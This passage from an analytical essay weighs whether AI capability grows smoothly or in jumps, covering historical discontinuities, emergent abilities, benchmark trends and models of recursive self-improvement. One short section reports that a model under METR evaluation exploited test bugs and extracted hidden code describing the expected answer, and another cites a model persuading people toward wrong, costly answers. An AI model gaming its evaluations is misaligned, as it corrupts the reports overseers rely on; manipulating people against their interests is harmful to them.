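People have also learned from the machines. The essayist Henrik Karlsson connects a burst of creativity among Go players with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program whose reasoning they could study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess and showed examples to four grandmasters, all of whom then did better on similar positions. This supports Deutsch, although the researchers had selected ideas that seemed teachable. The grandmasters still can't beat the programs, because knowing some of a program's ideas doesn't let a person calculate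 as it does.

### Past the experts, by quality or by volume?

Mathematics is a better test than games, since mathematicians can study a new method after a machine finds it. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Mathematicians' best earlier method for this case, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, used 49.

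AlphaEvolve beat a record that had stood for 56 years by generating and testing a vast number of candidates. A mathematician can check the answer line by line. The result shows that volume can produce something experts had looked for and missed, but speed and volume are enough to explain it, so it isn't evidence of a kind of thinking that people lack. A user who saw only the finished method couldn't tell whether it came from a deep insight or a very long search.

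The search worked because a computer could score every attempt quickly. Most questions about medicine, materials or politics have no such test, so an AI would have to wait for real-world results.

### When the world sets the pace

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that no mind can deduce everything from what it already knows. Finding out whether a treatment works requires a trial, and patients don't recover faster because the researcher thinks faster. Deutsch agrees, and adds that an AI would also need experiments to improve its own hardware. To an AI thinking a million times faster than a human, a day's wait for a result would feel like 2,700 years.

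As with Amdahl's law, the part of the work that can't be sped up limits the gain. If experiments take up five years of a ten-year project, instant thought only doubles its speed. A better mind might also need fewer experiments, by choosing more informative ones or learning more from each.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, surroundings and culture, so improving only the brain soon brings little further gain. He notes that most people with exceptional IQs don't achieve exceptional things, and that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions.

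Yudkowsky replied in the same year that chimpanzees don't become scientists in human surroundings. Both observations can be true. People's brains are so alike that their circumstances often determine who achieves more, but the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's is large enough to outweigh a shared environment. An AI could differ from people by more than people differ from each other, so the careers of people with high IQs are weak evidence of what it could achieve. It would also start with access to most of the books and many of the tools.

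In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that tasks and institutions limit how far AI can surpass people. They say biology has never set the limits of human ability, because people use tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They doubt that many real tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess does. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

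Election forecasting shows why there may be little room for improvement above the human level. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the favourite in each of many races has a 60% chance of winning. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to pick more than 60% of the winners. If experts already pick 58%, a more intelligent forecaster can expect to gain at most two percentage points.

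The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that a language model persuaded quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. The human persuaders weren't trained experts, so this is only a partial test. The comparison with assisted people has a weakness too. A person who uses an AI has to read and judge its work, and if the AI is much faster or better, the person eventually becomes the bottleneck. Chess players once improved their computers' moves, but they now add little to the best programs.

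Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI for important work, since they need time to test it and reorganise around it. That would delay AI's power over the world more than its capability. The room for improvement beyond human performance probably also differs greatly between tasks. Draughts programs have reached perfect play, and election forecasters may be near the best possible score, but nobody knows of a comparable ceiling in mathematics or software design. An AI could therefore take a large step in those two fields while hardly improving in others.

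## Have technology and AI advanced in jumps so far?

AI could advance beyond the human level gradually or in jumps, however far it can go. The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps, and AI test scores since 2022 show whether AI has done so yet.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts collected inventions that might have brought sudden progress on metrics such as the height of the tallest structure, and measured the jumps in years using the method described earlier. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports ten events with large, robust discontinuities across 37 trends, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Five more events had robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for Grace to call the departures remarkable.

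The Pyramid of Djoser is the closest of the ten to a step function. Over about seven thousand years, the tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen. Then, around 2650 BC, Egyptian builders reached 62.5 metres. At the old pace, the extra 49.5 metres would have taken about 43,000 years. Four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

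The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump for a different reason. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts calculates that, as a way to carry a military payload, their bomber was 351 years ahead of the trend. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, only some six years ahead of the ships, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years. When range passed the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the ocean, all the gains in speed since 1903 showed up in Atlantic crossing times at once.

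As in the three-component example, range was the bottleneck, and speed was already far ahead of it. Anyone following both trends could have predicted the jump. Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missile, because a rocket must go extremely fast to fly that far.

Some jumps also begin a faster trend. A material discovered in 1987 raised the highest known temperature for superconducting, or carrying electricity without resistance, by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and around that time the pace increased to 5.7. Grace suspects that the faster pace matters more in this case than the jump.

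We can't tell from these cases how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain them. Its main page counts 38 trends, of which twelve (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share is a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though it could be too low for some of them because the researchers checked several trends over only a short period.

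Two of the cases came from AI, and neither jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend. Ratings of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without such a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and made deep learning famous, made no such jump either, but this is weak evidence because its trend was based on only two earlier years of results.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that four in 50, or roughly 10%, would qualify. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies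 and found large, robust jumps in three, which is roughly in line with his guess of a third.

Excluding the printing press, the large discontinuities Sempere identified came on average 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. He therefore estimates a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has such a discontinuity at some point. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance that it ever has a large, robust discontinuity and, if it does, a 2% chance each year. Together these give a chance of about 5% in any particular decade. He warns that he made the adjustment by feel and might change it considerably with more thought.

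His method depends more on judgment than AI Impacts' does. For example, he counts wartime radar as a discontinuity because it improved so quickly that German submarines became much less effective. But radar went through several versions, and an engineer who charted each one might call the same history continuous.

Even if jumps are rare in any one ability, the chance of a jump in at least one of many can be fairly high. AI Impacts found about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of each trend, or about a 1% chance of a jump in a given metric per decade. But a forecaster may worry about many abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and chip design. If there were fifty and they were independent, the chance that at least one would jump within a decade would be 39%. Real abilities aren't independent, and the rate includes thousands of years of poor data, so the true figure could be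 very different.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers several reasons why AI might be more likely than earlier technologies to advance in a jump, and finds none of them compelling. One is that developers can copy a finished AI almost for free, so the first human-level system could quickly become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player also spreads quickly, but it replaces one that was nearly as good, so copying doesn't create a jump, though it can magnify one that has already happened.

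AI's uneven skills could also cause jumps. By the time a driverless car is safe enough for every road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars arrive. AI Impacts answers that drivers can usually adopt the good parts early, as they did with computer navigation, but it admits that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, ships could not adopt the speed of aeroplanes.

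### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as typical cases. Models do no better than guessing at these tasks up to a certain size, and then do much better.

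Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a model might have the same chance of getting each of a task's 20 parts right, but score a point only if it gets all 20 right.

| Success on each part | Average number of parts right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About one in a million |
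| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

As accuracy on each part rises from 80% to 99%, the average number of correct parts rises by about a quarter, while success on the whole task rises seventyfold. The same formula gives how often a learner correctly copies a skill of many steps. A researcher who tested three models, at 50%, 80% and 99%, would see two failures and then a success.

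Schaeffer and colleagues examined apparent jumps in performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Most of the jumps came from tests that gave no partial credit, either because they marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong or because they required an exact match with the correct text. When they scored the same answers by the probability the model gave the right choice, or by the number of edits needed to correct the text, most of the curves became smooth.

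Other features of a test can produce false jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions into one score can create an apparent threshold that disappears when researchers plot each group separately. Testing too few models can have the same effect. If there are only five, and the largest used many thousands of times as much computing power as the smallest, even a smooth curve may look like a sudden jump. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues revisited some of Wei's examples and found them accurately predictable.

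Partial credit isn't always the right measure, though. A program with 19 working parts and one fatal bug doesn't run, so its user cares about the last column of the table. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this point even though it predicts smooth progress. It adds that researchers may choose the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, in which case that measure couldn't have helped anyone predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that steady improvement often lay beneath a jump, but a model can still become useful suddenly.

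Later work has not ended the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues that compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance began to rise only once the loss fell below a particular value, and this threshold remained even with continuous scoring. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise reports research in which abilities are more closely related to loss than to the number of parameters.

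Some researchers also claim to have seen abrupt changes inside small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together. These shifts are harder to attribute to scoring, since none of the measures has a pass-or-fail threshold. But a reorganisation inside a small model as it learns to form words is much narrower than a sudden gain in general intelligence.

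Part of the argument is about the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use it for a sudden jump in accuracy, while others use it for any ability that developers didn't train for directly. An ability of the second kind can grow slowly. Some apparent jumps may also occur because larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt, which is an improvement in one general skill rather than the appearance of many new ones.

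By 2026, researchers had good evidence that the way a test is scored can create an apparent jump, and some evidence that a few jumps remain under better scoring, but they had not shown that general capability jumps. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so if different abilities appear suddenly at different losses, they will appear at different times.

### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

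Shah and colleagues plan their safety work around an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect general AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to computing power, data and research effort. If they are right, developers can test their safety methods on each system and expect the next one to be broadly similar. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities grow over time. If AI did a thousand years of research in a year, its capabilities could rise sharply during that year while still growing smoothly relative to the amount of research done.

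They think developers can cope without perfectly smooth progress, as long as sudden improvements are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump would be too large, for instance, if a new model could reliably do a task that the previous model could not do.

Their argument from first principles is that thousands of researchers are working on many separate problems at once. If a system needs all the solutions, a breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel out. With a hundred equal, independent lines of research, for example, total progress would vary only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as progress on a single line. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first, which leaves fewer big ones.

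They cite AI Impacts' survey as evidence that jumps are rare in practice, and several studies of language models:

- David Owen found that he could predict combined benchmark scores for models trained with ten times as much computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.
- Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting.
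- Ruan and colleagues found that one common factor behind many test scores rose smoothly as computing power increased 100,000-fold.

Owen's result allows for sizeable surprises, since a model that scored 70% instead of the predicted 50% would seem like a breakthrough. The other two results give stronger support.

Shah and colleagues also searched for individual tasks on which accuracy had jumped from chance to more than 90% between one model and the next, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a test its designers had chosen because larger models were getting worse at it. In both cases, developers had increased training computation about tenfold or more since the previous model, so a model trained with an intermediate amount might have had an intermediate score.

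Of the arguments for a future jump, they find threshold effects the most convincing. Perhaps many new tasks become possible at once when an AI can reason coherently for long enough. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps only models above a certain size. But performance with the prompt improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which it overtakes performance without the prompt. A user who always picks the better method therefore sees performance start to improve faster at that size, but doesn't see it jump.

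They conclude that thresholds will probably make little difference, because other technologies have thresholds too and still rarely jump. That is reasonable for the average threshold, but thresholds played a part in at least three of AI Impacts' ten largest cases. The 1919 flight and the intercontinental missile needed enough range to cross an ocean, and the nuclear bomb needed a critical mass. Two transatlantic telegraph cables arguably bring the count to five, since a cable can't carry messages across the ocean until it spans the whole distance. So most thresholds may cause no jump, while a large share of the biggest jumps still come from thresholds.

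Approximate continuity is less reassuring than it first appears, because it covers only the present approach to AI and is hard to test. Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their plans if a very different approach took over, and the brain-like learning that Byrnes expects would probably count as one. Testing is hard because nobody has a good measure of research effort.

Progress in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has advanced in a jump. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems went from about 5% to 25% within the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, they went from about 10% to 25%. Developers achieved these gains largely without bigger training runs, by training models to reason through problems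 at length. The gains look like a jump relative to the size of training runs, but may not be one relative to all the research that went into the new methods. A critic could fairly object that counting all that research would explain away almost any jump.

### A faster climb since 2024

Single tests are a poor guide to general capability, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its records, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. (A breakdown by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166.)

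Epoch finds that the best score began rising faster in about April 2024. It has since risen by around 15 points a year, some 90% faster than before. This is a change of slope rather than a jump, since no single model scores far above the trend line and the faster pace has lasted more than two years.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes a step hard to detect here. At 15 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden rise of 150 points, and the whole distance from GPT-4 to Astra is only about 41. If a company had covered that distance overnight, AI Impacts' method would record a discontinuity of less than three years, too small to count. The absence of a ten-year discontinuity is therefore much weaker evidence against a step in a field that moves this fast than it is for ships or pyramids.

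Internal data from Anthropic suggest that growth has sped up again. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

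The same data show how gradual progress can look like a jump. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after it. Once METR added models that Anthropic had not released, the scores no longer fit that reading and looked like a lasting acceleration. If a company improves its models every month but releases them twice a year, its progress will always look from outside like a series of jumps.

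The 1.9 figure warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. Epoch's index, which relies on public models, shows a fairly steady pace since 2024.

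### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers give models software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Timothy B. Lee lists some of the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
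|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months, and from o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled about every three and a half months. METR's fuller data, from January 2026, show much the same change, with a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. As with Epoch's index, this looks like a change of slope.

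The last row might also suggest a step, because Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the model that led two months earlier. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this already seemed much too conservative. But she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

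That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, which is almost a year of progress at the recent pace and about two years at the older pace. With this much uncertainty, there could have been a real step of that size or no step at all.

The uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks in the test. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When METR (2026) extended the test in January, it said that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. Claude Mythos reached "at least 16 hours" that spring, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. The test could not distinguish a model with a horizon of a week from one with a horizon of a month.

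A model's point on the chart can also move without any change in its ability, depending on whether researchers count attempts to cheat as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to exploit bugs in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

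The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every model equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and the analysis couldn't rule this out. It could happen if METR had recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks.

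The trend may also hold only for well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on real research work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, but they suggest that even the change in slope may be smaller in ordinary work.

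METR has begun to use other tests. One measure, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compares what people and AI systems spend to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and the result is the budget up to which an AI gets better value. Of six models, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, with improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. A graded score like this avoids the all-or-nothing effect in the 20-part example and has no obvious ceiling. In September, METR (2026) used a version of the same task as one of five to assess Claude Opus 5.5.

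The difficulty remained in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The most dramatic rise in scores in 2026 has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published these results for the best models.

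| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 3 September, with different supporting software | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model on the same day with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which it uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's methods for managing what information stays available to the model. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. A chart that ran from 0.50% to 99.9% would therefore combine progress in models with the effect of changing the harness.

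On the standard harness, the rise is still enormous, but it isn't necessarily a step. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds went from about 1 to 199 in March to 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Odds that grow at a steady rate produce an S-curve in the score, so the three results fit a fast but smooth improvement, though so few points would fit many other curves too.

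The choice of test makes such a rise more likely. Designers want new benchmarks to be hard for existing models, so scores usually start near zero, at the bottom of an S-curve. If models then improve even fairly quickly, scores shoot up within a year or two, even when general ability is rising no faster than before. Developers may also train specifically for a benchmark once it becomes famous. Epoch's index rose at its usual pace over the same months, which suggests that ARC-AGI-3 scores were on the steep part of their own S-curve while general capability stayed on trend.

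The rise still matters to anyone who had relied on that weakness. Someone who decided in March that AI couldn't work out unfamiliar rules would have seen the best model do so most of the time less than six months later.

### What a smooth total can hide

Scores on each benchmark tend to follow their own S-curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a chart of benchmark scores. Someone using it in 2013 might have predicted speech-recognition scores for 2015, but would have had no sign that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. If enough of these curves start at different times, their total rises steadily. Leahy makes a similar point about the small abilities inside a network.

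A steadily rising average is little help in predicting which ability will come next. Suppose an index is the average of forty skills, and one of them, writing working cyberattacks, goes from 5% to 95% between two releases. The index rises by only 2.25 points. If the other skills had been adding a point or two at each release anyway, the chart would show only a somewhat larger gain than usual.

The real index also masks some unevenness across fields. Lee puts Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the present pace.

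Steady overall growth doesn't guarantee that new methods will keep arriving as existing ones level off. If developers ran out of new methods, growth would slow. One discovery could also lead to many new methods at once, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier steady growth.

Shah and colleagues expect narrow jumps to do limited harm because a system's other weaknesses will still hold it back in real work. This protection shrinks as developers fix those weaknesses, because a jump in one of the remaining weak skills becomes more likely to remove the last bottleneck on a whole class of tasks. What AI can do could then change in larger and larger steps even while the index rises smoothly.

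## Would AI that improves AI climb in steps?

AI capability has climbed fairly steadily so far, with people doing most of the research. The climb could change shape once AI does more of the research. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

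Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, and many use the term even when people still do part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow, because later improvements may be harder to find or research may run short of something that intelligence can't replace, such as chips. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

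### How strongly do gains feed on themselves?

Many recent models describe the process with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA^r*

Here *A* measures AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* sets how much faster *A* rises when *A* is larger.

| *r* | Effect of doubling *A* on its speed | If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes | Shape of growth |
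|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 17 months | Between a straight line and an exponential |
| 1 | Twice as fast | 1 year | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | 8 months | Hyperbolic, infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | 6 months | Hyperbolic, infinite after 2 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to do this, but the equation could still describe a very large rise before it stopped fitting.

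Ord explains how recent models derive *r* from an older theory of research by the economist Charles Jones. In that theory, the speed of progress is proportional to *L^λ* × *A*^(1−*β*), where *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

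In the AI version, *A* is how efficiently AI uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to *A*, so *A* also takes the place of *L*. Multiplying the two terms gives *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*), so *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises its percentage growth rate by 15%. If *β* is 0.9 instead, the same doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

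In this model, the number of AI researchers grows while their intelligence stays the same. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticises similar forecasts for the whole economy because they depend on knife-edge conditions. An exponent slightly below 1 eventually leads to slower growth, while one slightly above 1 leads to infinity. That is a fair objection to forecasts of infinity, but the two cases can look much alike for a long time. By the time *A* has grown a thousandfold, which would be an enormous advance in either case, the percentage growth rate has fallen by 29% if *r* is 0.95 and risen by 41% if *r* is 1.05.

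Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which might apply if *A* researchers learned a little from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this when progress is continuous. Ord mainly argues that progress isn't continuous, which makes this kind of growth the normal case.

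### Each round takes time

If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone. The volume therefore rises in steps that each last about a tenth of a second. Recursive self-improvement works the same way, but its steps may last months or years, because developers have to design a new AI, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

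A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose each round adds *A*² to *A*, starting from 2, and takes one year.

| Time | Staircase | Continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*² |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 5 months | 2 | 12 |
| 6 months | 2 | Infinite |
| 1 year | 6 | |
| 2 years | 42 | |
| 3 years | 1,806 | |

The continuous version reaches infinity after half a round, before the staircase version has risen at all, because each tiny gain immediately starts producing further gains. In the staircase version, a gain can't contribute to further gains until the round ends.

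The staircase still grows very fast, and *A* has 417 digits after ten rounds. But *A* can't become infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds have finished by then and each has added a finite amount. This holds however large the steps are, as long as the generation time is fixed or can't fall below some minimum.

This difference can be hard to see in doubling times. In the first round *A* triples, and in the third it grows 43-fold, so its average doubling time falls from about seven and a half months to just over two. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero even though every round takes a year. Ord warns that rising growth rates, such as 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, are therefore not evidence of a rise to infinity.

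### What if the rounds get shorter?

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model in which AI that improves AI does climb in steps. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and Solomonoff considered what would happen if AIs running on those computers did the research needed for the next doubling. Each doubling would make the AIs twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. The total would be 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, by which time computer speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

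Ord proves that an infinite rise by a fixed date requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. He illustrates this with two extreme cases, to which I have added a first round of one year and a starting value of 1.

In one case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. But it goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, in just over two years. In the other case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. All the rounds together take about 101 years, while the gains add up without limit, so *A* becomes infinite after about 101 years. In the first 13 years it gains only about 14 points. A forecaster should worry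 far more about the first case, so whether growth would reach infinity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Solomonoff's rounds can't keep halving in length. Building each new generation of chips takes time, and developing a new way to make them can take decades. Training a better model takes months. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

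If every round of Solomonoff's model took at least a month, growth would still be very rapid, but computers would no longer become infinitely fast after four years. The first five rounds would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one would take a month. Computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 262,000 times as fast after five.

Ord thinks a path like this is plausible if each round multiplies capability by about the same amount. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI nears some limit. Drawn as a smooth curve, this is a lasting change of slope followed by the top of an S-curve. The only sudden jumps in level are the individual stairs.

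He adds that some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. An AI that gets 99% of tasks right makes about one mistake per hundred tasks. If it becomes perfect, the average time between mistakes is infinite, but its score has risen by only one percentage point. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so even an infinite horizon wouldn't show that an AI had surpassed people in general.

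### Stairs that break the trend, and stairs that don't

Ord's stairs differ from the steps that forecasters usually have in mind. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and each scores 7.5 points more than the last. A chart of its scores is a staircase, but each stair is predictable from the earlier ones. By AI Impacts' method, each stair is six months of progress made in six months, so the discontinuity is zero.

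A stair also breaks the trend when one round brings far more than earlier rounds did. This could happen if a round removed a bottleneck that had held back the whole system, or if each gain made the next much larger. The size of the break depends on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. In the *A*² example, the third round takes *A* from 42 to 1,806. The round before added 36 points, so on a straight line the new gain equals 49 rounds of progress. The earlier round also multiplied *A* by seven, so on an exponential curve the new gain equals only 1.9 rounds. If each round takes a year, subtracting the year the third round took leaves a discontinuity of 48 years on the straight line and less than one year on the exponential.

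Cunningham and colleagues describe another way recursive self-improvement could produce something like a step. AI may be very good at improving one part of model training, such as code whose speed a computer can measure, and much worse at improving another, such as the design of the network. As with Amdahl's law, the part that AI can't improve limits the gain. If that part uses half the computing power, overall efficiency can at most double until somebody improves it too.

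Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because it is held back by whatever AI hasn't learned to improve. A series of spurts, one for each part of the research that AI takes over, would resemble the jumps in the step model. But if the spurts overlapped, overall progress could look smooth. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary spurts are likely, but they don't predict a regular series of them.

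### Hanson's growth modes

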